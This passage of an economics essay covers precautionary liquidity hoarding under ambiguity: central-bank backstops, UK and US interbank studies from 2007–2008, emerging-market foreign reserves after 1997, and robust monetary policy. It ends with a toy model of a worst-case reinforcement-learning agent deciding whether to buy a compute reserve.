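A bank that knew it was likely to be last would lose from the change. If the central bank moves only a little money, that loss is tiny compared with the other banks' gains, because the bank had already chosen the best plan for itself. This is a good defence of small interventions but not of large ones.

### Help only in the extreme case

Central banks can also act as lenders of last resort, lending to banks that nobody else will lend to. Suppose the central bank promises 20 to every bank hit by the second wave, and nothing to anyone else. The banks, with their doubt of 0.02, now let those in the first wave withdraw 111.8 instead of 104.0. They keep only 88.2 for each bank in the second wave, and the central bank's 20 raises that to 108.2.

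The central bank's promise leads banks to set aside less of their own money for the second wave. Economists call this moral hazard when public insurance makes people take less care, but these banks had been setting aside too much. If only one wave comes, the banks in need get 7.8 more and the central bank pays nothing. Trusting banks would also shift money towards the first wave, but a marginal shift would bring them no gain in itself, because their money was already where it was worth most. For the doubting banks, the shift adds about 60 percent to the direct value of a small promise.

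If the central bank instead promised the 20 to banks in the first wave, the banks would again arrange to have 111.8 in the first wave and 108.2 in the second. But the central bank would have to pay in every crisis, so the expected cost would be four times as high. In a crisis with one wave, all the extra money would end up with banks that did not need it. Caballero and Krishnamurthy extend this to many waves and conclude that the central bank should cover the last wave first and then work backward.

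The central bank's promise works only if banks believe it. The central bank may also prefer not to keep it, since much of the benefit comes from what banks do before any money is paid. Caballero and Krishnamurthy think the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which the US Federal Reserve arranged, mattered mainly because it signalled that the Fed was ready to step in if things got worse.

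### UK banks after 9 August 2007

On 9 August 2007, BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from funds that held US subprime mortgage securities because it could not value them. Short-term lending markets froze the same day. In *Precautionary Hoarding of Liquidity and Inter-Bank Markets*, Acharya and Merrouche (2012) used daily data from January 2007 to June 2008 to study how ten large UK settlement banks, through which most other banks make their payments, responded.

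UK data are useful for studying hoarding because each bank set its own target for how much to keep on account at the Bank of England, which supplied that amount and paid interest on it. The balances therefore reflect the banks' demand for cash. After 9 August 2007 the ten banks held about 30 percent more than before. A statistical test for lasting jumps, with no dates specified in advance, detected one of 24 percent around 11 September, soon after the banks' first chance to change their targets. It detected another of 15.5 percent on 13 March 2008, as the investment bank Bear Stearns was collapsing.

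After September 2007, the banks started to hold more cash on days when they could expect heavy payments, such as those around public holidays. The volume of payments had not changed, so they did not need the extra cash for ordinary business. Banks that relied less on retail deposits, or whose share prices had fallen further, held more than the others. The three banks with the most loans relative to retail deposits raised their cash targets soon after the crisis began, while the three with the fewest waited until 2008.

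The hoarding also made borrowing more expensive. Before the crisis, overnight interest rates between banks were lower on days when the settlement banks had more cash, as one would expect if they lent out their spare cash. During the crisis this link weakened or reversed, and secured lending shrank on days when the settlement banks held more cash.

### Fear of the borrower

Banks may also stop lending because they fear that the borrower will fail, which economists call counterparty risk. Acharya and Merrouche give two reasons to doubt that this was the only cause. First, the effect on interest rates was about as large for loans secured by UK government bonds, which the lender could keep if the borrower failed, as for unsecured loans. Second, the rates on unsecured loans between pairs of banks depended on the lender's own position. During the crisis, a lender whose target for its own reserves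 was one standard deviation higher charged 1.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more, which is a small amount. Borrowers with larger reserves paid less.

In *Stressed, Not Frozen*, Afonso, Kovner and Schoar studied overnight loans between US banks around the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008. In the two days after the bankruptcy, large banks with many bad loans paid 24 basis points more than before, so lenders had become more sensitive to borrowers' credit risk. Weak banks had the most reason to hoard cash, but they did not lend less than strong ones, and total lending hardly changed.

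Spreads for the largest banks fell steeply after the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG on 16 September, but small banks kept paying more. Afonso and colleagues think the rescue convinced lenders that the government would not let large banks fail. A rescue could also calm banks that were worried about their own access to cash, as in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model, but that worry would not explain why lenders had charged weak borrowers more than others.

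The two studies may both be right. They cover different periods, and Afonso and colleagues found no disruption in the US overnight market on the dates when UK banks began to hoard. The UK market depends on a few large banks, while hundreds of banks lend in the US market. US banks also had less reason than UK banks to hold spare reserves, because the Federal Reserve paid no interest on them until October 2008. Afonso and colleagues add that weak banks may have kept lending to avoid looking weak. There was little sign of either fear in Canada. *Crisis Management in Canada* used records of loans between banks in 2008 and 2009. It found that banks' willingness to pay for cash stayed low for almost the whole crisis and that their view of counterparty risk barely changed.

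The two fears can also reinforce each other. Yorulmazer (2013), in *Uncertainty, Liquidity Hoarding, and Financial Crises*, points out that a sound bank may hoard because a rumour could make other banks see it as a bad risk. Its hoarding leaves less cash for the rest, which gives them more reason to hoard. A bank may also keep cash in the hope of buying assets cheaply from banks that are forced to sell, and its accounts would look the same as those of a bank that hoards out of fear. Yorulmazer adds that when banks hoard, money the central bank puts into the market as a whole may never reach the banks that need it. Northern Rock, a UK mortgage lender, borrowed £14 billion directly from the Bank of England in 2007, and the Bank's governor told Parliament that getting the same sum to it through the market would have taken many billions more.

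### Expected losses and the fall in US lending

Berrospide (2013), in *Bank Liquidity Hoarding and the Financial Crisis*, studied how hoarding affected lending to firms and households. He used quarterly accounts of about 7,500 US banks from 2005 to 2009, and counted a bank as a hoarder if the share of its total assets held in cash, securities and other liquid assets rose by more than 3 percentage points during the crisis. Hoarders' lending went from growing by 1.2 percent a quarter to shrinking by 0.1 percent. Lending growth at other banks slowed from 2.2 to 1.8 percent.

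When funding markets were under stress, banks added more cash if their securities had lost value, if they had set aside more money for bad loans, or if they had promised more credit that customers had not yet used. Berrospide takes the first two as signs that banks were preparing for losses they expected. He estimates that hoarding reduced the hoarders' annual loan growth by 3.4 percentage points. Bank loan growth fell by 12 points at the time, and he attributes more than a quarter of that fall to the precautionary motive.

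This probably overstates the effect on total US lending, because the 3.4 points apply only to the hoarders, and the averages Berrospide reports imply that these were about a fifth of all banks. Banks with few good borrowers would also have ended up with more cash without meaning to hoard it. He tried to correct for this by replacing each bank's actual hoarding with its predicted hoarding, and still found a large effect. But bank size, capital and losses can reduce lending in other ways too, so a prediction based on them does not fully solve the problem.

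### Does novelty trigger hoarding?

All of these findings can be explained without ambiguity. A bank that knew exactly how likely it was to lose its funding would also hold more cash when that chance rose, just as the household with logarithmic utility saves more when its income becomes riskier. Weak banks hoarded more in the UK, as one would expect if they were responding to known risks.

Caballero and Krishnamurthy suggest a test. Risk aversion alone should make people cautious whenever risk is high, while ambiguity aversion should make them especially cautious about new kinds of risk. Markets seized up when LTCM nearly failed in 1998, while hedge funds were still unfamiliar, but barely reacted when another hedge fund, Amaranth, suffered large losses in 2006. The 1987 stock market crash caused far more alarm than a smaller one in 1989, and the default of the Penn Central railway in 1970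 did more harm than a similar default by Mercury Finance in 1997.

These pairs are suggestive, but Caballero and Krishnamurthy picked them by hand, and the events differed in other ways. In their model, doubt has no effect when cash is plentiful, so markets may have stayed calm in 2006 because investors had plenty of cash, not because they had learned from 1998. Afonso and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Furfine, who found neither hoarding nor fear of counterparties in the US overnight market during the LTCM crisis. If novelty were enough to cause hoarding, it would probably have appeared there. But trading desks and other lenders may have hoarded while banks' overnight lending went on as usual.

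The UK data fit the idea of novelty somewhat better. Reserves first jumped after it emerged that nobody could value certain securities. They jumped again when the collapse of Bear Stearns showed that lenders might refuse even loans backed by highly rated securities, which banks had assumed they could always get. But both events also raised the ordinary risk of running out of funding. Hoarding can also continue after a danger becomes familiar. Berrospide notes that US banks still held large voluntary reserves in the late 1930s, years after the bank runs of the Great Depression.

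The statistical studies are not designed to settle the question. Berrospide controls for anything that affected all banks equally in a given quarter, so that he can compare banks with different losses. This also removes the effect of any doubt that all banks shared, and in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model all banks have the same degree of doubt. A better test would compare banks that had similar losses and funding but differed in whether they had dealt with that kind of shock before.

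### Firms and their credit lines

Firms also need cash in a crisis, and many rely on credit lines, which let them borrow up to an agreed amount whenever they like. Caballero and Krishnamurthy apply their model to these firms. Each firm worries that by the time it needs the money, its bank will be in trouble and lend on worse terms. The firm therefore borrows early, which leaves the bank with less to lend to firms that need money now.

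Suppose a firm has a 0.2 chance of needing 100 next quarter and would lose 40 if it could not get the money. Drawing its credit line today and keeping the cash costs 1 in interest. The firm thinks the chance that its bank would refuse later is between 0 and 0.2. If it uses the average of 0.1, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8, so it waits. If it has maxmin preferences, it uses the worst case of 0.2, which raises the expected loss to 1.6, so it draws the line now. Like the household that does not trust its insurer, the firm doubts its lender, so it replaces insurance (the credit line) with self-insurance (cash).

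Firms draw on their credit lines in crises. Caballero and Krishnamurthy cite Gatev and Strahan, who found that firms did so when interest rates on commercial paper, a common kind of short-term company debt, rose relative to those on government debt, as in the autumn of 1998. Berrospide reports that unused credit lines at large US banks fell from 16 to 12 percent of their lending capacity between the third quarter of 2007 and the second quarter of 2009. Much of the decline came when the banks were losing heavily on their securities. He thinks firms may have hurried to borrow while their banks could still lend, though unused lines also shrink when banks cancel them.

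It is harder to tell whether ambiguity makes firms hold more cash in general. Acharya and Merrouche note that corporate finance research has long linked cash to the difficulty of borrowing, since firms that cannot easily borrow against future profits save more of what they earn. They do so even when all the odds are known. A firm that puts off building a factory because its future profits are ambiguous will also have more cash, but only because it has not spent it. And ambiguity could reduce cash holdings if shareholders doubted the projects the cash was meant for and wanted it paid out. A rise in company cash during uncertain times is therefore weak evidence of precaution. Early use of credit lines is better evidence, because the firm pays interest on money it does not yet need.

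### March 2020 and March 2023

The 2020 pandemic was a very unfamiliar shock, and in March firms drew hundreds of billions of dollars from credit lines. But many of them had lost most of their sales, so they would have needed cash even if they had known the odds. The US Federal Reserve's response more closely resembles the promise in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model. On 23 March it announced that it would buy company bonds. Companies could soon sell bonds to private investors again, weeks before the Fed bought any. The Fed eventually bought about $14 billion, although it had announced support of up to $750 billion. The Fed and the government did much else in the same weeks, so the recovery in bond sales can't be attributed to the promise alone.

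The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 looks less like a response to novelty. The bank had lost money on government bonds because interest rates rose, one of the oldest risks in banking. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, and customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described this kind of run in 1983. Each depositor runs because the others may, even if everyone knows the odds. Three days after the withdrawals, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and the Fed offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value. Both measures would reassure depositors whether they feared a run or did not know which bank would be next.

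## Central banks: foreign reserves after the 1997 Asian crisis, and policy under a doubted model

A central bank can lend its own currency to banks and firms that run short of cash, but it cannot create dollars. Many emerging economies borrow in dollars, so their central banks keep foreign reserves, mostly bonds and deposits in major currencies. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 these reserves grew far beyond what the usual rules required, and economists still disagree about why.

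### How Asia ran out of dollars

In mid-1997 Korea owed foreign banks about $70 billion due within a year and held about $34 billion in reserves. Indonesia owed about $35 billion and had $20 billion, and Thailand owed about $46 billion and had $31 billion. These shortfalls did not matter as long as the banks kept renewing their loans, but when the banks stopped, the three countries could not pay.

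The official figures also overstated what the central banks could spend. Thailand had promised most of its reserves to currency traders in forward contracts, which left it with less than $3 billion when it gave up the baht's fixed exchange rate on 2 July. Korea had deposited much of its reserves with foreign branches of its own banks, which needed the money to repay their loans. In December, soon after Korea agreed on a rescue with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), its usable reserves dropped below $4 billion. In 1998 output fell by about 5 percent in Korea, 8 percent in Thailand and 13 percent in Indonesia.

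Korea rebuilt its reserves to $52 billion by the end of 1998 and had about $430 billion at the end of 2025, more than twice its short-term foreign debt. The average emerging economy held reserves worth a little over 10 percent of its GDP in the mid-1990s and nearly twice that by 2009 (Lee and Luk 2018, *The Asian Financial Crisis and international reserve accumulation*). Emerging and developing economies together held about $0.7 trillion in 2000 and $8 trillion in mid-2014. The IMF stopped splitting its data into advanced and emerging economies in 2015, so there is no later official total for this group. Worldwide reserves were about $12 trillion in 2014 and $13 trillion in late 2025, so the rapid growth ended about a decade ago.

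### Insurance against a sudden stop

Economists call it a sudden stop when foreigners quickly cut off lending to a country. In 1999 Pablo Guidotti, Argentina's deputy finance minister, suggested that a country should hold enough reserves to pay all the foreign debt due within a year. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed the idea, and it became known as the Greenspan-Guidotti rule. The older rule was to hold enough to pay for three months of imports.

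The Greenspan-Guidotti rule takes no account of how likely a sudden stop is or what reserves cost. Jeanne and Rancière (2011), in *The Optimal Level of International Reserves For Emerging Market Countries*, include both. In their model a sudden stop has a known chance π each year. When it comes, the country has to repay its short-term debt, a share λ of its output, and its output also falls by a share γ. The government can insure itself by holding reserves, which it pays for with long-term debt that foreigners cannot call in during the crisis. Each dollar of reserves costs it π + δ a year until a sudden stop comes, where π is the fair price of the insurance and δ is the extra cost of borrowing long-term. The best ratio of reserves to output is

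ρ = [λ + γ − z(1 − (r − g)λ/(1 + g))] / [1 − (π + δ)z]

where r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate, and z is the percentage by which the government lets consumption fall in a crisis. It depends on relative risk aversion σ and on the price of insurance:

z = 1 − p^(−1/σ), with p = 1 + δ/(π(1 − π − δ))

If δ were zero, insurance would be fairly priced, z would be zero, and the government would hold λ + γ, enough to cover the whole loss. Since δ is positive, it holds roughly z less.

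Jeanne and Rancière's baseline has a 10 percent chance of a sudden stop each year, short-term debt of 10 percent of output and an output loss of 6.5 percent. The term premium δ is 1.5 percent, the interest rate r is 5 percent, growth g is 3.3 percent and risk aversion σ is 2. Covering the debt and the output loss in full would take reserves of 16.5 percent of output. But the marginal utility of consumption is p = 1.17 times as high in a sudden stop as in normal times, so the government accepts consumption that is z = 7.5 percent lower. It therefore holds only 9.1 percent of output, slightly less than the 10 percent the Greenspan-Guidotti rule requires.

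The table shows how the answer changes with the two assumptions that matter most for Asia.

| Expected output loss | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% of output | 9.1% | 15.0% |
| 15% of output | 17.6% | 23.5% |

Korea now holds reserves worth about 23 percent of its GDP. Jeanne and Rancière conclude that their model can explain the reserves of many emerging economies, but can explain Asia's only if governments expect very costly crises and are highly averse to risk. Jeanne (2007) had also found a ratio of about 10 percent easy to explain, but warned that the best level is very uncertain because it depends on quantities that are hard to measure. In *Sudden Stops, Productivity and the Optimal Level of International Reserves*, Mihailov and Nasir (2022) add production to the model and arrive at an optimal level of 7.5 percent.

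An expected loss of 15 percent is less extreme than it sounds. Indonesia's output had been growing by about 8 percent a year before it fell by 13 percent, so by 1998 it was some 20 percent below what people had expected. A government that had just seen this could reasonably raise its estimate of γ without distrusting its probabilities.

Reserves can also prevent a crisis. If lenders fear that a government will not repay, they demand higher interest, which makes it less able to repay. Corsetti and Maeng, in *The Theory of Reserve Accumulation Revisited*, show that a government can rule out such a crisis by holding enough reserves to repay its debt whatever lenders believe. The reserves prevent the crisis without being spent, which may explain why governments seem reluctant to use them in ordinary downturns. But this motive accounts for holdings of at most 3 percent of GDP.

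### Insurance or cheap exports?

Governments may also have bought dollars to promote exports. When a central bank sells its own currency for dollars, the currency weakens and the country's exports become more competitive. Michael Dooley, David Folkerts-Landau and Peter Garber argued in 2003 that Asian countries were pursuing growth in this way. On their account, the reserves were a by-product, and a government would keep accumulating them even if it were sure that no crisis would come.

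Aizenman and Lee (2005), in *International Reserves*, tested the export and insurance explanations for reserves in developing countries. They measured the export motive by the growth of a country's exports and how low its prices were for its level of income, and the insurance motive by its openness to foreign capital and whether it had recently had a crisis. The export variables were statistically significant, but their effect on reserves was close to zero and much smaller than that of the insurance variables.

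Reserves are valuable insurance in Aizenman and Lee's model because banks use short-term deposits to finance long-term projects, as in Diamond and Dybvig's account of bank runs. If foreign depositors leave and the country has no reserves, the banks must abandon unfinished projects. Aizenman and Lee calculate that well-managed reserves reduce this loss from large to minor.

They also found that countries in the same region as a crisis increased their reserves afterwards, while most others did not. Governments elsewhere had read the same news from Asia, so the news alone does not seem to have prompted the increase. Governments may learn to distrust foreign lenders mainly from experience, but countries near a crisis are also in more danger, because lenders often withdraw from a whole region at once.

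An important limit of the test is that its data end in 2000, before most of the accumulation. China, which came to hold far more than any other country, did not have a major financial crisis in 1997, and it controls capital flows. Lee and Luk leave it out of their study for these reasons, citing Jeanne's argument that the Chinese state used reserves to make its citizens save more, which kept the currency cheap. Matsumoto combines the two motives in one model. In it, reserves protect a country against sudden stops and make its currency cheaper, which attracts foreign firms whose investment raises productivity. How fast a country should accumulate then depends mainly on how much its borrowing costs rise with its debt and how much it costs foreign firms to enter. Matsumoto finds these two factors can explain much of the difference between countries.

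### The dollars behind bank deposits

The Greenspan-Guidotti rule covers only the money that foreigners might withdraw. But a country's own residents can also lose faith in its currency and exchange their bank deposits for dollars. Suppose short-term foreign debt is 10 percent of GDP and bank deposits are 100 percent. If residents try to convert a tenth of their deposits, the demand for dollars doubles.

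Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2008), in *Financial Stability, the Trilemma, and International Reserves*, therefore compare reserves with M2, a broad measure of the money supply that includes most bank deposits. Countries with a larger M2 relative to output held more reserves. Reserves also varied with how open a country was to foreign capital, whether it could borrow in foreign currency, and its exchange-rate policy. These variables seemed to explain reserves better than short-term debt did. The link with M2 helps explain why Asian countries, with their large banking systems, held so much. It also makes the right amount harder to estimate than if reserves only had to cover foreign debt, because a government can only guess how many of its citizens would panic.

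In 2011 the IMF proposed a yardstick for reserves that covers withdrawals by both foreign investors and residents. For a country with a fixed exchange rate, it adds 30 percent of short-term debt, 15 percent of other foreign portfolio investment, 10 percent of M2 and 10 percent of annual exports, and the country should hold 100 to 150 percent of the sum. The weights come from the worst tenth of the losses that countries suffered when their currencies came under pressure. The yardstick is somewhat like maxmin preferences, since it sets reserves for a bad case regardless of its probability. But that case is based on past losses, so it may be milder than the worst case a government can imagine.

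### Is distrust needed to explain the reserves?

The models above mostly assume that governments know the odds.

| Model | What the government is unsure of | Reserves it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Jeanne and Rancière | Whether a sudden stop comes, with known odds | 9.1% of output in the baseline |
| Mihailov and Nasir | The same, in an economy with production | 7.5% of output |
| Corsetti and Maeng | Whether lenders will lose faith in it | Up to 3% of GDP |
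| Lee and Luk | Whether its model of income is right | About a quarter of the rise in Korea |

Jeanne and Rancière's formula gives an estimate of how much doubt would add to reserves. Suppose the government has maxmin preferences and thinks the chance of a sudden stop may be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, but pays a price for insurance based on 10 percent. While it is less than fully insured, its worst case is 20 percent, and insurance is underpriced at that chance. It therefore raises its reserves from 9.1 to 16.5 percent of output, which is full insurance. Doubt about the odds alone cannot take reserves higher, because any more would leave the government better off in a sudden stop than in normal times. Its worst case would then be a 5 percent chance, at which the extra insurance is overpriced.

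If the government is unsure how large the loss would be and thinks output might fall by up to 15 percent, it plans for 15 percent and holds reserves of 17.6 percent of output, even if it trusts the odds. If it also doubts the odds, it holds 25 percent, a little more than Korea does today. Distrust could therefore explain Asia's reserves without extreme risk aversion, but a government that trusted its probabilities and expected a very bad crisis would hold nearly as much.

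Lee and Luk tried to measure this doubt for Korea. They used the permanent-income model of Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, replacing the consumer with a social planner representing the government, and savings with reserves. They searched quarterly data from 1965 to 2015 for a lasting change in Korea's behaviour, without specifying its date in advance, and found one in the fourth quarter of 1997. After it, Korea saved like a planner with a discount factor of 0.991, up from 0.981.

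Saving data cannot show whether a saver has become more patient or more doubtful. Lee and Luk used pre-crisis returns on Korean shares to separate the two, getting a discount factor of 0.957 and a θ of 0.41. They assumed that the crisis did not change Korea's patience, so θ had to fall to 0.34 to explain its saving afterwards. The detection error probability fell from 25 to 19 percent, so the doubt is still about as large as economists consider reasonable. In a separate exercise, they fitted the model to Korea's average reserves before and after the crisis, and the change in apparent patience explained 24 percent of the increase in reserves over five years.

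This result shows that distrust of the model can account for part of the reserve build-up, but not that it did. Lee and Luk's planner has quadratic utility, so ordinary risk cannot make her save more. Yet they estimate that the variance of the persistent part of Korea's income was six times as large after the crisis as before. A prudent planner would have saved more in response, and that extra saving would be attributed to doubt in their model. They reply that explanations based on risk need implausibly high risk aversion. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but prudence may still explain part of the build-up.

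Lee and Luk also cite a survey of Korean manufacturers. On an index where 100 is neutral, the average outlook fell from 103.6 before the crisis to 86.1 after it, while the spread of the answers over time stayed the same. They take this as a sign of worst-case thinking, in which doubt lowers the expected outcome without changing its variability. The survey is weak evidence for or against this reading, because business may have got worse, and a doubting planner, like the doubting consumer, could honestly report the forecast of her approximating model.

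### What reserves cost

Reserves earn the low interest rate on US government bonds, while the country holding them usually pays a higher rate on its own debt. If the gap is 1.5 percentage points, the figure Jeanne and Rancière use, holding reserves of 25 percent of GDP instead of 9.1 percent costs about 0.24 percent of GDP more a year. If the gap is 5 points, the extra cost is 0.8 percent. In 2006 the economist Dani Rodrik put the cost to developing countries at close to 1 percent of their GDP a year.

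When many countries accumulate reserves, they also harm each other. Countries cannot all sell more abroad than they buy, so governments that all try to keep their currencies cheap partly cancel out each other's efforts. Their demand for safe bonds pushes down the interest those bonds pay. Because no one knows the right amount of reserves, governments compare themselves with their neighbours. The IMF thought in 2011 that this probably made perceived needs rise along with actual holdings, so a country may think its reserves are too small only because others have increased theirs.

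A central bank may also doubt whether it will be able to use its reserves. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice as much as in a typical year of the previous decade. Gold stored at home is hard to freeze, but its price varies more than that of short-term bonds.

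Jeanne and Sandri (2016), in *Optimal Reserves in Financially Closed Economies*, advise governments to think more about how to use reserves in a shock than about the target level. A government that distrusts its forecasts will find it hard to spend reserves in a crisis, because it fears that something worse will follow. Korea's reserves fell from $264 billion to about $200 billion between March and November 2008, and investors began to treat $200 billion as the minimum Korea should hold. The government therefore felt able to spend much less than it held.

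### Swap lines and shared reserves

On 29 October 2008 the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend Korea's central bank up to $30 billion in exchange for won, an arrangement called a swap line, and made the same offer to Brazil, Mexico and Singapore. The won jumped the next day. In March 2020 the Fed offered Korea another swap line, of $60 billion. Because the Fed can create dollars, a swap line costs it almost nothing to keep ready. But the Fed chooses who gets one, and most emerging economies have never had one.

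Countries can also pool their reserves. Suppose each of ten countries has a 10 percent chance of needing 100 in a given year. Alone, each would have to hold 100 to be safe. If the crises are independent, a pool of 300 is enough in all but about 1.3 percent of years, so each country needs to put in only 30. But if all ten crises come at once, each country gets back only the 30 it paid in. If a government has maxmin preferences and does not know which case it is in, it plans for the second and will not let the pool replace any of its own reserves.

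East Asian countries set up a regional reserve pool after the crisis. It began in 2000 as a set of swap agreements, the Chiang Mai Initiative, and now amounts to $240 billion. Members can draw only 40 percent of their allowance without also agreeing to an IMF programme, and none of them drew on it in 2008 or 2020. The 1997 crisis spread through neighbouring countries within months, and a regional pool protects its members least in that kind of crisis, when many of them need money at once.

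A swap line or a reserve pool is insurance from a provider that may refuse to pay, and Peter and Ying's buyers wanted less insurance when they were unsure the insurer would pay. A government's own reserves cost more, but it can use them without anyone's permission, unless they are held in a country that might freeze them. Distrust of other governments may therefore explain the preference for reserves over pools better than a government's distrust of its own forecasts does.

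A government could also act before a crisis in other ways, such as by discouraging borrowing. Young (2011), in *Robust Policymaking in the Face of Sudden Stops*, finds that governments that cannot commit to policies in advance act early only in special cases, one of which is when the government doubts its model of the economy while households and firms trust theirs.

### Interest rates in a dark room

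Central banks also set interest rates without being sure how they will affect the economy. In 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, defended small changes by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". VoxEU's *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty* connects this remark with a 1967 paper by William Brainard, which showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. Early robust-control models of monetary policy seemed to imply that the policymaker should use more.

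Suppose inflation is 2 percentage points above target. If the central bank does nothing, a share a of this gap will remain next year. Raising the interest rate by x points lowers next year's inflation by kx. The bank wants to minimise

(2a − kx)² + ¼x²

where the second term stands for the harm that a higher rate does to output. Its best estimates are a = 0.8 and k = 0.5. In the table, the doubtful number is either equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of its range, or the bank plans for whichever value does most harm. The range is 0.25 to 0.75 for k and 0.6 to 1 for a.

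| What the bank is unsure of | Rate rise, known odds | Rate rise, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| How strongly rates work (k) | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| How long inflation lasts (a) | 1.60 | 2.00 |

The 1.42 reflects Brainard's result that the bank raises rates a little less when k is uncertain, because a larger rise also makes next year's inflation harder to predict. In the worst case, rates have less effect on inflation, and the bank raises them still less. Each point does the same harm to output for a smaller benefit. Doubt about a leads the bank to raise rates more. The bank leaves some inflation in place to spare output, so the worst case is that inflation lasts longer than expected. With known odds, uncertainty about a makes no difference to the bank's choice, because moving rates cannot reduce that uncertainty. The same certainty equivalence applies to the permanent-income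 consumer.

So how boldly a policymaker should act depends on what it distrusts. In the standard robust-control model, the imaginary opponent shifts the shocks to the economy, which is closer to changing a than to changing k. This is probably why the early papers found that a policymaker who doubts its model should act boldly. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock) found this in most cases but not all, and *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty* likewise concludes that the robust rule probably responds more strongly to inflation. *Policymaking under uncertainty* (Barlevy, 2009) applied robust control to a version of Brainard's problem and found caution there too, so the method does not always favor bold action. In the example, if the bank thinks a higher rate might raise inflation, the plan that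 does best in the worst case is to do nothing.

Even doubt about k does not always make a robust central bank cautious. If the harm from higher rates is much smaller, 0.01x² instead of ¼x², a bank that trusts its model raises them by 3.08 points. A bank that knows the odds on k raises them by 2.48 points, for the reason Brainard gave. The robust bank raises them by 3.20 points, because it now fears doing too little as well as too much, and chooses the rise at which the two errors are equally bad.

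Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank should also act more aggressively when it knows the odds but is unsure how persistent inflation is. Any gap left next year will last for an uncertain time, so a smaller gap reduces the uncertainty about later years. The example above does not show this effect because it stops after one year.

Brainard's advice also works less well when people foresee it. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) summarises a paper by Stéphane Dupraz and colleagues in which firms and workers know that the central bank will be cautious. They therefore expect higher inflation, and acting on that expectation pushes inflation up. In the simplest version of the model, the bank ends up raising rates as much as it would have without caution, and inflation is further from its target. In a version where people take time to learn what is happening, the bank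 can start cautiously but must catch up later. Central bankers still argue about this, and BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) put the question to India's central bank in May.

The central bank of an emerging economy has more to doubt in its model, above all the exchange rate. Leitemo and Söderström (2005) studied a small open economy and found that doubt can make policy bolder or more cautious, depending on the kind of shock and which part of the model the bank doubts. Andre and Medina (2022), in *Optimal robust monetary policy*, found the same for an emerging economy. A bank that doubts only how its exchange rate responds to interest rates should react more strongly to both changes in demand and rises in costs. A bank that doubts only how demand is determined should react more strongly to changes in demand but less strongly to rises in costs.

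## A worst-case planner with a reserve: carrying the economics over to an AI agent

Some artificial intelligence (AI) programs plan much as a central bank does when it sets interest rates against its worst-case model. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program called an agent takes a series of actions and receives numerical rewards for the results. It plans with a transition model, which gives the probability of each situation that could follow each action. An ordinary agent uses one model and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. A robust agent has a set of models. It judges each plan by its expected reward under the model that is worst for that plan, then picks the plan that scores highest. This is the maxmin rule applied to a series of decisions.

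Economists derived precautionary saving from rules like this. In a simple example, a robust agent also stockpiles money or computing power (compute), but modest changes to the example reverse the result.

### How a robust agent plans

The value of being in situation s is

V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) }

Here a is an action, r(s, a) is its reward, γ is the discount factor, and P(s, a) is the set of probabilities that the agent's models allow for the next situation s′. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites 2005 papers by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui for this approach. The consumer who doubts his income model solves a similar equation, except that his imaginary opponent is penalized for each distortion. The agent's opponent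 faces no penalty but must choose probabilities from P(s, a).

The opponent in this equation makes a new choice at every step, which can make the agent more cautious than its information justifies. Even if the agent knows that a storm will come on Monday or Tuesday but not both, the opponent can send one on each day.

Such an agent doubts a probability only in the sense that its set contains several values for it, and the program doesn't have to feel fear. The parts of the economic models correspond roughly to parts of the agent as follows.

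| In the economics | For the agent |
|---|---|
| Uncertain income | Uncertain task demands |
| Wealth | Compute or money |
| Safe asset | A reserve it can be sure of using |
| Insurer | A human operator who can supply more |

The analogy is loose in two ways. A household usually has steady needs and an unsteady income, while the agent has a steady budget and unsteady needs, though either can run short. A household also enjoys spending its wealth, so it gives up pleasure today when it saves. The agent gets reward only from its tasks, so compute is useful to it only for completing them.

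### One task and one reserve

An agent has a task worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The task may need extra compute to succeed. The agent's best estimate of the chance of this is 0.05, but its set of models allows anything from 0.01 to 0.2. The agent can pay 0.1 in advance for a reserve that would cover the extra compute.

An agent that relies on the 0.05 expects 0.95 without the reserve and 0.90 with it, so it does not buy the reserve. The robust agent plans for 0.2, so it expects 0.80 without the reserve and 0.90 with it, and buys it. It would give up as much as 0.2 for the reserve, four times as much as the other agent would.

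The two agents choose differently only because the robust agent distrusts its model. Neither is averse to risk, just as the permanent-income consumer with quadratic utility had no ordinary reason for precaution. An observer who saw only the purchase could not tell the robust agent from one that believes the chance is 0.2.

An agent with multiplier preferences behaves slightly differently. If its approximating model gives a probability of 0.05, it buys the reserve when θ is below about 0.73. Like the multiplier bettor with Ellsberg's urn, it becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. With θ = 1 it does not buy the reserve, but it does if the task is worth 2 and the reserve costs 0.2.

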